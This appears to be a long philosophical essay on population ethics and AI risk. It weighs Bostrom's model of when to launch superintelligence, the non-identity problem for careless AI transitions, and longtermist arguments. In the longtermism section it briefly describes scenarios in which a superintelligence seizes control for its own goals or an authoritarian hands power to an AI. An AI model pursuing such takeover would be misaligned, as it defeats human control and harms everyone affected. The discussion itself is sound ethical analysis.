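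When the last person dies may matter less to further-loss theorists than the 99 per cent comparison suggests. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but cannot rebuild the population. She asks whether this differs meaningfully from complete extinction, and suspects that most people would see little point in humanity surviving this way. Torres notes that estimates of the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to persist run from 150 people to 40,000. Parfit's sudden loss should therefore come when recovery becomes impossible, which could be some time before the last death. On an equivalence view, nothing special happens at that point, except that the survivors may realise that recovery is impossible and despair.

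One of the four concepts in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) is that catastrophes that cause extinction differ from others in kind, not just in degree. But in the superintelligence paper, Torres writes that equivalence theorists would see only a difference of degree. Presumably Torres means that the difference in kind lies in what people suffer when they know that everything is ending, which would make the two statements compatible.

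Benatar is the best-known defender of a pro-extinction view. He distinguishes killing-extinction from dying-extinction, in which people stop having children, and accepts only the second. So he would condemn the drones and the instant killing and welcome the childless ending. His position is closer to Narveson's than it first appears, because both accept the procreation asymmetry. If one in a thousand of the 128 million children born each year has a life that is bad on balance, 128,000 people a year could complain about being created. If births stop, no one could make that complaint. Anyone who accepts the asymmetry and considers only complaints about being created must therefore prefer the childless ending. Narveson can reply that existing people have an interest in having children and a secure old age, but then humanity should continue only because its present members benefit.

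### Finneron-Burns on extinction as a wrong

Narveson's claims are mostly about what would be good or bad. In 2017, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns used Scanlon's contractualism to reach a similar conclusion about right and wrong.

Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent many people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or early death, and traumatise them. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. The end of civilisation is an impersonal loss, which gives no individual grounds for rejecting a principle. As for unborn people, she holds that wronging someone means failing to take her interests into account. To judge a principle that allows people not to create someone, they have to ask what burdens she would bear if everyone followed it. She would not exist, so she would bear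 none, and nobody would have failed to consider her interests.

The violent killing is clearly wrong on this account, and so is the instant killing if death harms its victims. Torres quotes her as saying that no one could reasonably reject a principle allowing extinction if it had no involuntary bad effects on the interests of current people. The childless ending does not clearly pass this test, even if every adult chooses it freely. The newborn in the table loses 20 points without her consent. She could reject a principle that lets everyone stop having children, unless the alternative would burden somebody more. An adult who had to bear and raise an unwanted child might well lose more than 20 points, and then the newborn's objection fails. If many adults would gladly have children in return for modest help, her objection looks much stronger, and a contractualist could require the rest of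 society to provide that help.

Contractualism is also hard to reconcile with the figures for the last 1 per cent. Torres's comparison assumes that badness rises in proportion to the number of deaths, but a contractualist doesn't add complaints together. The strongest complaint against killing everyone is the newborn's, for the loss of 85 years of life, and she would have an equally strong complaint against a killer who murdered only her in the same terrifying way. So a contractualist can readily condemn extinction but has difficulty explaining why it is so much worse than a single murder.

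Finneron-Burns published a book, *What We Owe to Future People*, in 2024 and is still working on the question of extinction. Her Western University profile, *Elizabeth Finneron-Burns*, lists a current project on whether there would be anything bad or wrong about causing or allowing human extinction, and whether people owe it to their ancestors to preserve the species.

### Can possible people have weaker claims?

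Beard and Kaczmarek agree with Finneron-Burns's reasons for thinking extinction wrong, but argue that contractualists can have further reasons. They do not claim that never existing is worse for anyone. If never existing were equivalent to a life at zero, a possible person whose life would be worth 100 would have a complaint of 100 if nobody created her, which is larger than any murder victim's complaint in the table. Finneron-Burns had already objected that this view would make even everyday activities wrong, because almost every act prevents somebody from existing.

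Beard and Kaczmarek's own proposal relies on Parfit's idea that a good life can be good for someone without being better for him than never existing. The philosopher Krister Bykvist first put this idea forward in 2007. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens. If we decide not to create Bobby, who would have a welfare of 100, we therefore ignore the interest he has in the outcome where he exists and is glad to exist.

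Finneron-Burns also argues, following Rivka Weinberg, that existence cannot be an interest because it is a precondition for having interests. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that this would rule out too much. If we create Sam with a life of −50, he can object to having been created, so an objection cannot fail merely because it concerns being created. This is a good reply to Weinberg's point, but it does not show that Bobby has a claim, since Bobby, unlike Sam, does not exist in the outcome he would object to. The two sides disagree about whether that matters. Beard and Kaczmarek concede that their arguments could not force an unwilling contractualist to change her mind.

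Beard and Kaczmarek also respond to Johann Frick, who defends neutrality about adding happy people partly by appeal to road safety. When officials decide how much to spend on safer roads, they ignore the well-being of any descendants the people they save will have. Beard and Kaczmarek point out that officials also ignore descendants with bad lives, which neutrality does not recommend, and suggest that officials do so because they know almost nothing about the descendants' lives. Officials do count the effects on people not yet born when a policy aims to improve those people's lives, as with research into genetic disease. But that example is weaker evidence against neutrality than it seems, because someone can care about how well future people live without thinking it good to create more of them.

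The most useful part of Beard and Kaczmarek's proposal is its answer to the worry that possible people would have claims against everything we do. They separate comparative claims, which people have when an act would leave them better or worse off, from existential claims, which concern being created at all. They suggest that comparative claims take priority to a greater or lesser degree, and the proposal's implications depend almost entirely on that degree.

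Suppose that an existential claim counts for a tenth of its size. Someone who would have a life worth 80 then has a claim of 8, and a couple who would each lose 5 points by having an unwanted child ought to have one. Beard and Kaczmarek observe that many people think nothing could oblige those who don't want children to have them, so a tenth is probably too much. At a hundredth, the claim is only 0.8, and almost any real cost of raising a child outweighs it. Extinction through childlessness then remains permissible when people don't want children. For anyone who accepts that the killings are wrong even without existential claims, this is the only one of Torres's cases in which such claims could change the verdict.

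The number of possible people does not strengthen the case against extinction, because contractualists compare claims one at a time. If 500 trillion possible people each have a claim of strength 0.8, the strongest claim among them is still 0.8. A couple deciding against a third child faces an equally strong claim from that possible child.

A further difficulty is that humanity could survive in many ways, each with different people in it. Suppose one possible future contains a thousand people and another contains a thousand different people, all with lives worth 80. If humanity goes extinct, both groups have unmet existential claims. If only one group comes to exist, the other has unmet claims of exactly the same strength. Judged by the strongest unmet claim, extinction is therefore no worse than either kind of survival. Scanlon allows numbers to break a tie between equally strong claims,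 which would count against extinction because it leaves two thousand claims unmet rather than one thousand. But the same tie-break would favour a future of two thousand people over one of a thousand different, equally happy people, and contractualists have generally wanted to avoid any such preference for larger populations.

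## What follows if only people alive today count

On the theories described so far, people who never exist have no complaint, but decisions about AI can still be good or bad for people who do exist. The simplest way to apply such a theory is to consider only what would be best for people alive today. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) applies this approach to when, if ever, to launch a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has long argued that preventing extinction should be a global priority, largely because of the people who might live in the far future. When he leaves those people out, he finds that launching early is often worthwhile even at a large risk of killing everyone.

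Bostrom leaves future generations for a later analysis, along with "arcane" matters such as whether digital minds have moral status, and he writes that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy. In the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he added that he would not endorse counting only people alive today, all things considered, though this stance might be one component of a more plausible view, like a faction in a "moral parliament". The stance is also narrower than most person-affecting views. Most would count Parfit's child who steps on broken glass a century from now, because she will exist anyway, but Bostrom's calculations leave her out.

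### The 97 per cent threshold

Suppose people have L0 years left on average without superintelligence, and L1 years if a launch succeeds. A launch fails with probability x, and failure kills everyone at once. Launching now therefore gives people (1 − x) × L1 expected years on average, which is more than L0 whenever x is below 1 − L0/L1.

Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). For L1 he assumes that superintelligence would lead to medicine that stops ageing. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year, and someone whose risk stayed at that level would live about 1,400 years on average. The threshold is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. Because about 170,000 people already die every day, Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for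 an otherwise fatal condition.

This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure, which Bostrom told a commenter he had picked "somewhat arbitrarily" as an illustration. If a successful launch added only twenty years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 per cent. One commenter asked why everyone should expect to get the treatment. If one person in a hundred got it and the rest still had 40 years, the average would be 53.6 years and the threshold about 25 per cent. Another commenter pointed out that a failed launch could leave people alive in conditions worse than death. If failure always meant lives as bad as the 1,400-year lives are good, the threshold would be about 49 per cent.

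### How long to wait

Few people propose launching immediately or never, so Bostrom's next model lets the risk fall while people wait. Let m0 be the yearly chance of dying before a launch (1/40), m1 the yearly chance after a successful one (1/1,400), and p0 the risk of a launch today. If safety research reduces the risk at a continuous rate r, a launch after t years gives each person

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−r·t))/m1

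expected years. The first term covers the years people live while waiting, and the second covers the years after launch, for those who survive the wait and the launch. Setting the derivative to zero produces a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

If safety research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the rule is to launch when the risk falls to 18.6 per cent. Reaching that level takes eight months from a starting risk of 20 per cent and a little over nine years from 50 per cent. If progress is slower, people should accept more risk, because waiting achieves less. If research removes 1 per cent of the remaining risk a year, they should launch at 69 per cent.

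The death rate in this model is too high for short delays. A yearly rate of 1/40 matches a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, but among 8.3 billion people it means about 570,000 deaths a day, more than three times the 170,000 that Bostrom cites. Most deaths occur among the old, so a population can have 40 years left on average and still lose less than 1 per cent of its members each year. At the actual rate of about 0.75 per cent, the rule is to launch once the risk falls to 6 per cent, and the wait from a starting risk of 20 per cent grows from eight months to about eleven years. People alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but even at 1 per cent a year the wait is more than eight years.

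### Discounting, quality of life and diminishing value

Bostrom then adds three refinements, each building on the last. One is that each person discounts the later years of her own life, whereas Parfit objected to giving other people's harms less weight because they come later. At 3 per cent a year, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth about 33 years today, and an expected 40 is worth about 18. If waiting does not reduce the risk, the highest risk at which launching is worthwhile falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent.

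The next refinement makes life after a successful launch twice as good as life now, which raises that threshold to about 72 per cent. Finally, Bostrom lets extra years count for less the more years someone already has, since few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot. With the curvature he takes from health economics, a life 35 times as long is about 14 times as valuable, before discounting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes the following waits for safety progress of 10 per cent a year:

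| Risk of a launch today | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic model | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| And life twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And diminishing value of years | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

All of these figures use the high death rate. With the actual one, the "launch now" for a 20 per cent risk in the third row becomes a wait of nearly two and a half years. This is a much smaller correction than in the basic model, because both discounting and the promise of a better life make waiting costly even for people who survive it. (A commenter who re-ran the basic model also found a slip in Bostrom's results for slow safety progress. Where he lists a wait of 14.3 years for a 95 per cent risk, his own formula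 gives 31.4.)

### Fast development, then a short pause

Safety research may not progress at a constant rate. Bostrom argues that researchers will learn fastest once a superintelligence-ready system exists, because they can then study the system itself and use it to help with the work. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first 0.3 years after that point, 25 per cent for the following year, and much more slowly after that. Pausing for those 1.3 years cuts the risk roughly in half. If the system is already available, the best pause is 1.3 years when the initial risk is 20 per cent and a little over six years when it is 80 per cent.

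In a further version, decision-makers can also speed up the period before the system exists. If the system would otherwise arrive in ten years and the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best policy is to skip the ten years and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 8.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom sums up the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It depends heavily on the assumption that safety research does much better with a finished system to study, and on developers and governments actually pausing. Bostrom lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire, such as driving the work into military programmes or becoming a permanent ban.

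### The old, the young and the worse off

Bostrom argues, without giving figures, that giving priority to the worse off favours earlier launches. People who are poor or ill have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and the old and the sick may not survive a long wait. A rival view, which he calls the "full cup", holds that dying before about seventy is bad but living much longer adds little. This view favours longer waits, because the young could lose their normal lifespan and the old would gain little. Bostrom rejects it because he thinks people undervalue long lives mainly because of the illness and loneliness that come with old age today.

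His averages understate the conflict between generations. A healthy twenty-year-old already has the yearly death rate he expects people to have after a successful launch. Leaving aside any gain in quality of life, she should therefore prefer to wait as long as waiting reduces the risk and her death rate stays low. A frail person with a 10 per cent chance of dying each year should want to launch as soon as the risk falls to 48 per cent, again assuming safety progress of 10 per cent a year.

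Suppose the choice is between launching now at a 20 per cent risk and launching in ten years at 7 per cent. The frail person can expect 1,120 years if the launch is immediate but only about 485 if she has to wait, so she has a complaint of 635 years against the pause. The young woman can also expect 1,120 years from an immediate launch, but about 1,303 from a later one, so her complaint against launching now is 183 years. A contractualist who compares complaints one at a time, and measures them in expected years, would side with the frail person even if she were the only person in her position. This is uncomfortable because it would expose billions of people to a higher risk for the sake of one person's very long life.

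### What living people want

Several critics argue that Bostrom leaves out much of what living people care about. In the LessWrong discussion, Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours later launches, but concern for elderly parents favours earlier ones, so the two may roughly cancel out. He thought the wish that humanity should continue belonged in a separate analysis of extinction risk. He conceded too much to the critics there, because extinction would frustrate that wish in people alive today, and a theory that counts only existing people could still take this into account.

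How much this would count depends on how strong such wishes are. A commenter who defended the paper cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, whose participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. But even a mild wish changes the timing a lot. The reader who found the slip calculated that, with a 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent yearly progress, the wait would grow from eight months to eleven years if people gave up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for later generations. People could still expect to live 1,008 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6 per cent to about 6 per cent.

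The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes a similar complaint about preferences, and adds that Bostrom does not mention consent. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000, though he offers no survey. He thinks requiring everyone's consent may be too much, since it would amount to a ban, but he would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree. He also calls Bostrom's statement of the limits of his analysis a "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion while others act on it. On the forum, Bostrom said that the patient in the surgery example presumably makes the final decision, and that people can study the trade-offs regardless of who should decide. That is a fair defence of studying the trade-offs, but a patient who chooses surgery risks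 only her own life, whereas a government or company that launches a superintelligence also risks the lives of people who have refused.

The reader who re-ran Bostrom's model also discussed a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. In the simple model, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of 97 per cent of people, with the rest living 1,400 years. Either way, each person can expect 42 years, slightly more than the 40 she has now. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous, but anyone who cares even a little about humanity's survival should prefer it to the gamble, because about 250 million people would be left alive.

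Bostrom answered that he had not called a 97 per cent risk acceptable, only shown that life expectancy rises up to that level of risk. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. Inequality does distinguish the two cases. The distinction between killing and allowing is less convincing, because launching a system that will probably kill everyone is more than allowing technology to progress.

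### People born during a pause

About 128 million people are born each year, so a ten-year pause would add some 1.3 billion people by launch day. A calculation that counts only people alive today leaves them out. The totals below, in billions of expected life-years, compare launching now at a 20 per cent risk with launching in ten years at a 7 per cent risk. They ignore deaths among the new children before launch.

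| Who counts | Launch now | Pause, with Bostrom's death rate | Pause, with the actual death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 8.3 billion people alive today | 9,300 | 8,490 | 10,080 |
| Also everyone born in the next ten years | 10,730 | 10,170 | 11,750 |
| Everyone alive on launch day | 9,300 | 10,170 | 11,750 |

The rule behind the last row, which makes the pause look best, is hard to defend because it counts children born during a pause but ignores those who would be born after a successful launch today. Part of the pause's advantage is that more people exist by launch day, and person-affecting views deny that adding happy people is an improvement in itself.

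The middle row counts children under both policies. Each can expect about 1,307 years with a pause and 1,120 without one. If we assume Bostrom's death rate, that difference is too small to outweigh the losses of people alive today. But the pause would change when most couples conceive, so many of the children would be different people under the two policies. With the halving times of one year and ten years used earlier, between about 185 million and 920 million of the 1.28 billion children would exist either way. The row also counts a child as losing her whole life if a failed launch kills her parents before they conceive her, although she would never exist to complain. On a wide view in Thornley's sense, we should object to creating a person with a barely good life instead of a different person with a wonderful one. That view might allow the comparison between different children, but its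 defenders would still have to account for the children never born.

So a strict complaint theorist would stay close to the top row when deciding whether to pause. There the death rate matters more than the children do, because with the actual rate the pause is better even for people alive today. (If safety research removed only 1 per cent of the risk each year, launching now would be better on either death rate.)

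Once the children exist, however, they count like anyone else. A child born in 2030 has no complaint against a pause without which she would not exist, but if a launch kills her in 2036, she has a complaint against the launch. At a 7 per cent risk, about 89 million of the expected deaths would be children born during the pause. So when the ten-year pause ends, decision-makers must count people they could properly leave out when it began.

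In Bostrom's basic model the launch does eventually come, although the reader who re-ran the model suggested that it never would because each year's population would again prefer to wait. The best launch date depends on the current risk, which falls every year, so a population that wants to wait three years will want to wait two years a year later. New births can still postpone the date. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and yearly progress of 10 per cent, today's population, ageing to a death rate of 1 per cent, would plan to launch after about eight and a half years. If births kept the death rate at 0.75 per cent, the people alive at that point would prefer to wait almost three years longer. Bostrom worries that if the decision-makers are never very old or very sick, each new cohort could have its own reasons for delay. If healthy twenty-year-olds always made the decision, and cared only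 about how long they would live, they would keep waiting for as long as safety research made any progress.

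## Worse lives for different people: the narrow principles

A careless transition to advanced AI could leave humanity alive and still make its future much worse. Suppose governments let companies put powerful systems in charge of farming, finance and public administration before anybody knows how to correct the systems' mistakes. People alive today gain a little because the systems arrive sooner. But the mistakes build up, and two centuries later most people are poor and depend on machinery that nobody can repair, though their lives are still worth living. After a slower, more careful transition, people two centuries from now would live far better. They would also be different people, because a decision on this scale would by then have changed who was born. In the table, A and B are populations of ten billion with no members in common, and everyone born in the meantime fares equally well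 either way:

| | Careless transition | Careful transition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 8.3 billion people alive today | 75 | 72 |
| Population A, two centuries later | 20 | — |
| Population B, two centuries later | — | 80 |

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit described a case with the same structure, which he called Depletion. A community uses up its resources and lives slightly better for two centuries, after which its descendants live much worse than people would have if the community had conserved. The risky energy policy that he contrasted with the technician's neglected tank also has this structure, but there the community gains a higher standard of living and the later catastrophe kills and injures thousands. In his last essay, Parfit changed the example to a cheap policy that increases global warming, causing floods, droughts and heat waves that kill many people in later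 centuries.

### The argument, premise by premise

For the AI transition, the argument that nobody has been wronged runs as follows:

1. If the transition had been careful, nobody in population A would ever have existed.
2. The people in A have lives worth living.
3. A life worth living is not worse for the person who lives it than never existing.
4. So the careless transition is not worse for anyone in A.
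5. It is not worse for anyone in B, because they never exist, and it is better for people alive today.
6. An act that is worse for no one wrongs no one.
7. So the careless transition wrongs no one.

The careful transition leaves each living person 3 points worse off, so on Curran's test 8.3 billion people have a complaint against it, while no one has a complaint against the careless transition. A theorist who considers only complaints should therefore conclude that governments ought to choose the careless transition.

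Premise 1 depends on the two-century delay. If the trouble began thirty years after governments made the decision, more than half of the people then living would already have been conceived at the time of the decision, so they would have ordinary complaints. Leaking nuclear waste could plausibly take centuries to hurt anyone, but mistakes by AI systems might hurt people within a few years, so a real careless transition would probably have many victims with ordinary complaints.

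Premise 2 is a stipulation. In practice, some of ten billion poor people would surely have lives that were bad on balance, and they could complain about being created. But a careful transition would also produce some such people, so their complaints matter here only to the extent that carelessness produces more of them.

Parfit points out that the argument works whether or not creating someone can benefit her, although Premise 3 looks like the place to object. If creating someone cannot benefit her, the people in A are no worse off for existing, and if it can, the careless transition has benefited them.

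The remaining premise, premise 6, is the moral one, and it is false if an act can wrong people without making them worse off, as the airline's refusal wronged Smith. Parfit considered whether ordinary ideas about blame could supply an objection. Suppose a drunken driver hits you, and you lose a leg. A year later war breaks out, and if you had kept the leg, you would have been conscripted and killed. The driver has saved your life, but he is still to blame, because he could predict only the injury. A minister who backs the careless transition while believing that the same people will exist either way is like the driver, since she thinks she may be making them worse off. A minister who has understood the argument does not think this, and Parfit compares someone in her position to a surgeon who scars an unconscious patient's face to save his sight, knowing that the operation will not be worse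 for him.

The comparison with the surgeon is imperfect, since it's unclear whether existence compensates the people in A as sight compensates the patient. Parfit thought the more important difference was that there was an alternative with different people in it. The community could have had better-off descendants, just as Clare could have had a child who lived to eighty. He concluded that the objection has to mention people who might have lived. He first stated it as the principle that it is bad if the people who exist have worse lives than other people would have had in their place. He admitted that this principle was unfamiliar and that he had no adequate reply to people who rejected it. He also admitted that if he had thought the point about identity made a moral difference, he would have been tempted to keep quiet about it, so that people would not become less concerned about the distant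 effects of policies.

### No difference, or some

Parfit thought it makes no moral difference whether a bad effect is worse for particular people, a position he later called the No Difference View. In his best argument for it, he compares two medical programmes when there is money for only one. Pregnancy Testing would find and treat women whose condition will give the child they are carrying a certain disability. Pre-Conception Testing would find women with a temporary condition that causes the same disability, and advise them to wait two months before conceiving. With either programme, 1,000 children a year would be born without the disability instead of 1,000 with it, but only Pregnancy Testing would make particular children better off than they would otherwise have been. Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile, and he would have chosen Pre-Conception Testing if it helped in a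 few more cases.

Others disagree. On what Parfit calls a Two-Tier View, we have a moral reason to avoid bad effects of this kind, but a weaker one than if the effects were worse for someone. If the reason is half as strong, Pre-Conception Testing has to succeed in 2,000 cases a year to match 1,000 successes from Pregnancy Testing.

A Two-Tier theorist who adds up gains and losses could still easily condemn the careless transition. People alive today gain about 25 billion points from it, while replacing B with A loses 600 billion. The careful transition is therefore better as long as losses of this kind count for more than about 4 per cent of ordinary ones, even if we ignore every generation after the one in the table. The lower weight matters more when the gains and losses are closer in size. Suppose a safety measure prevented the same 600-billion loss but took 400 billion points from living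 people. It would be worthwhile on the No Difference View, but not if the loss counted for half as much as an ordinary one.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit stated the principle behind his view more carefully and called it Q. If the same number of people would exist in two outcomes, the one in which people have a lower quality of life is worse. Q applies whether or not the same people exist in both outcomes. When they do, it agrees with the ordinary idea that it is bad to make people worse off. Parfit thinks we should also follow Q when the people are different. Q implies that the careless transition has the worse outcome.

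But Q would no longer apply if the careful transition led to a population one person smaller, and AI futures will almost never contain the same number of people. Parfit thought it implausible, as a general principle, to prefer whichever outcome has the higher average quality of life, which is the obvious way to extend Q. He admitted from the start that Q needed a wider theory. Many people also dislike Q because it is impersonal, ranking one outcome as worse without specifying whom it is worse for. Parfit eventually replaced Q with a wide principle about how much each outcome benefits the people in it.

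### Boonin accepts the conclusion

Q is about which outcomes are worse, so someone can accept that the careless transition has the worse outcome and still deny that it is wrong. David Boonin defended this position in a 2014 book on the non-identity problem. In his example, Wilma conceives a child with a disability because she can't be bothered to take some pills that would have let her conceive a different, healthy child. Boonin concedes that it is implausible to say she does nothing wrong, and even more implausible to say this of a rich society that, to raise its standard of living slightly, adopts an energy policy that kills tens of thousands of people five centuries later.

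He softens these verdicts by comparing them to a common view about charity. Most people think it would be better for a rich person to save a distant child's life by giving a modest sum to an aid agency, but they don't think she acts wrongly if she keeps the money. So people already accept that someone may decline to make things go much better, even when she would lose little by doing so. The comparison fits Wilma's case, and perhaps the careless transition in the table, which leaves people poor. It fits the energy policy less well, because the rich person fails to rescue a child, whereas the policy causes deaths. An AI transition whose systems killed people two centuries later would be like the energy policy.

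Parfit replies with his own principle that it is wrong to make things go much worse if we could have done something else that was worse for no one, violated no one's rights and had no other moral flaw. If taking the pills would be no burden to Wilma, he argues, refusing them would be wrong, so an act can be wrong without being worse for anyone. If the pills did impose a serious burden, she might be entitled to refuse them, but that would be because there is a limit to what morality can demand of her.

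This reply has limited bearing on the AI case. In the table, the careful transition leaves everyone now alive 3 points worse off, so Parfit's principle doesn't apply. It would apply if nobody gained from carelessness, but companies and governments usually hurry because they expect to gain. Still, if carelessness is wrong when nobody gains from it, it is hard to believe that a gain of 3 points each makes it acceptable. Parfit's case against Boonin depends on which principle is more plausible, and Boonin's defence is that every rival solution has worse implications than his. If the wide principles turn out to have serious problems, his position looks better.

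### Average welfare and AI

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of many of our choices. Because someone with a person-affecting view may not think extinction very bad, Greaves and MacAskill also discuss AI catastrophes after which the future still has a large population. In one, a superintelligence takes control and settles other star systems in pursuit of its own goals, perhaps with a workforce of AI minds whose lives matter morally. In another, an authoritarian leader uses superintelligence to take over the world and eventually hands power to a system that shares his goals. They claim that if the number of future people will be large and roughly fixed either way, nearly everyone should agree that it is good for those people's lives to go better. Their 2019 draft described this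 as raising the expected average well-being of future people.

"The Case for Strong Longtermism" uses deliberately cautious figures. It puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1 per cent this century, and assumes that spending a billion dollars would reduce that chance by a hundredth. On its lowest estimate of the number of future beings, 100 trillion, each $100 spent would then do as much good as saving 100 lives. By comparison, it estimates that $100 spent on bed nets against malaria saves about 0.025 lives. If the catastrophe lowered average welfare from 80 to 20 instead of ending all lives, the loss would be three quarters as large, and each $100 would do as much good as saving 75 lives.

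On a narrow view, however, the 75 does not count, because the two futures contain different people. Greaves and MacAskill reply in a footnote that narrow approaches are implausible because they treat futures with different inhabitants as impossible to rank. So their argument from AI should persuade someone who is neutral about adding people but accepts something like Q. It gives Boonin no reason to change his mind about what we must do.

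They then move from what is best to what we ought to do. They argue that we ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small, and doing so would violate no serious rights.

### Better but not required

In *Staking Our Future*, a reply to the 2019 draft, Mogensen questions this last step. He grants that the effects of our choices on the far future may matter most in ranking outcomes, but he doubts that this means we must act accordingly.

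Mogensen first argues that high stakes do not always create obligations. Scanlon imagines Jones, trapped under electrical equipment in a television station and receiving painful shocks. We can rescue him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Many people think we ought to rescue him no matter how many viewers miss the match, even though enough viewers' enjoyment could add up to more good than his relief. But future people in a careless world lose far more than these viewers would, and Mogensen thinks the main issue is the non-identity problem.

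His main example is Conception or Delay. Hiroko has an infection, and if she conceives now, her child will be blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child who can see. Mogensen assumes for the example that blindness lowers welfare, so suppose the two children's lives would be worth 60 and 80. Most people think she ought to wait. But if her only options were the blind child and no child, most people think she may have the child. If her only options were the sighted child and no child, most people think she may have none. By these judgments, 60 is permissible when the alternative is no child, and no child is permissible when the alternative is 80. Mogensen asks why 60 should then be wrong when the alternative is 80.

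This doesn't prove that Hiroko may go ahead, as he admits, because permissions do not always chain together. We may break a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to save a life at great risk to ourselves, and we may play video games instead of taking that risk, but we may not break the promise in order to play video games. Still, he argues that anyone who thinks Hiroko must wait owes an explanation, and he rejects the ones he considers. One is that waiting asks little of her, because only the original choice lets her become a mother without having a blind child. Mogensen replies that we can imagine her being just as happy childless, and she still seems free to have the blind child when her only alternative is to have none. Saying that waiting is better doesn't help either, since having a happy child may also be better than having none, and nobody thinks Hiroko has to do that.

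Hiroko's single choice affects far less than the whole future, so Mogensen extends the case to repeated choices. If Hiroko may conceive without delay once, she may presumably do so each time she faces the same choice, and may plan in advance to do so. If each choice loses 20 points, thirty billion of them would lose as much as replacing population B with population A. By Mogensen's reasoning, the whole series would still be permissible.

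This is the weakest part of his argument. People commonly think that a rich person may refuse any one request for charity but not every request throughout her life. If a permission can cease to hold when choices are repeated in that case, the same might be true in Hiroko's. Someone who thinks high stakes create obligations would expect this, and would reject the plan while accepting the single choice.

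Mogensen also notes that our intuitions about these cases seem to depend on what we consider normal. People who think Hiroko should wait to avoid having a blind child do not think she should wait a year to have a child with unusually sharp senses. He expects future people to be richer and healthier than we are, so improving the future will mostly mean replacing people with good lives by others with even better ones, where the intuition that we must choose the better lives is weakest. This applies well to a choice between futures at 80 and 95, but much less well to the careless transition, which leaves people at 20. Mogensen is also sceptical that a standard of normality can matter this much morally.

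To explain how something can be better without being required, Mogensen borrows a distinction from the philosopher Joshua Gert. A reason can be strong enough to justify an act without being able to require it. The chance to save a life at great risk justifies missing lunch with a friend, but it doesn't require anyone to give up an afternoon of video games, whereas the promise of lunch does. On what Mogensen calls the Non-Requiring View, the goodness of a life that we could create is a reason of this kind. It can justify creating that person even at some cost to others, but never requires it. (He adds that the badness of a miserable life can require us not to create it.)

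On this view, a government can justify choosing the careful transition even though living people lose 3 points. If it chooses the careless one, the effect on later people does not make that choice wrong. The view therefore avoids the absurd result that the careful transition is forbidden, but it still allows the careless one.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill answer the non-identity objection with the example of climate change. Almost all the expected damage will fall on people who are not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change which people are born. If effects on such people can't create obligations, then considerations of welfare might not oblige governments to fight climate change, a conclusion Greaves and MacAskill call clearly incorrect. A narrow theorist can reply that some of the victims will exist whatever we do and so have complaints.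 But such people become scarcer as the decades pass, and the paper cites the Stern Review, a 2007 study of the economics of climate change, as predicting that the vast majority of the damage will occur after 2100. Mogensen could say that governments have good reason to act for the sake of those later people without being obliged to. Anyone who finds that too weak for climate change should also find it too weak for AI.

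### Amy, Bobby and a third option

Boonin and Mogensen are part of a growing group. Thornley lists eight philosophers who accept that we may create a person with a barely good life instead of a different person with a wonderful one, so he doesn't rest his case against narrow views on the claim that this verdict is unacceptable. He relies instead on the choice between Amy, Bobby and both. Narrow views permit creating either one when those are the only options, but once creating both is possible, two of the three options give someone a complaint under Curran's test:

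| Option | Amy | Bobby | Complaints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amy alone | 1 | — | Amy, 9 |
| Bobby alone | — | 100 | None |
| Both | 10 | 10 | Bobby, 90 |

A narrow theorist has to decide which options are now permissible, and Thornley argues that every answer is bad.

Suppose she says that creating Amy alone is still permissible. She then permits this even though creating both Amy and Bobby would be better for Amy, would add only a good life, and would leave the two equally well off. Her best reply is that creating both harms Bobby, who could have had 100. Thornley answers that this is a reason to create Bobby alone, but not a reason to create Amy alone with 1, since Bobby gains nothing from never existing.

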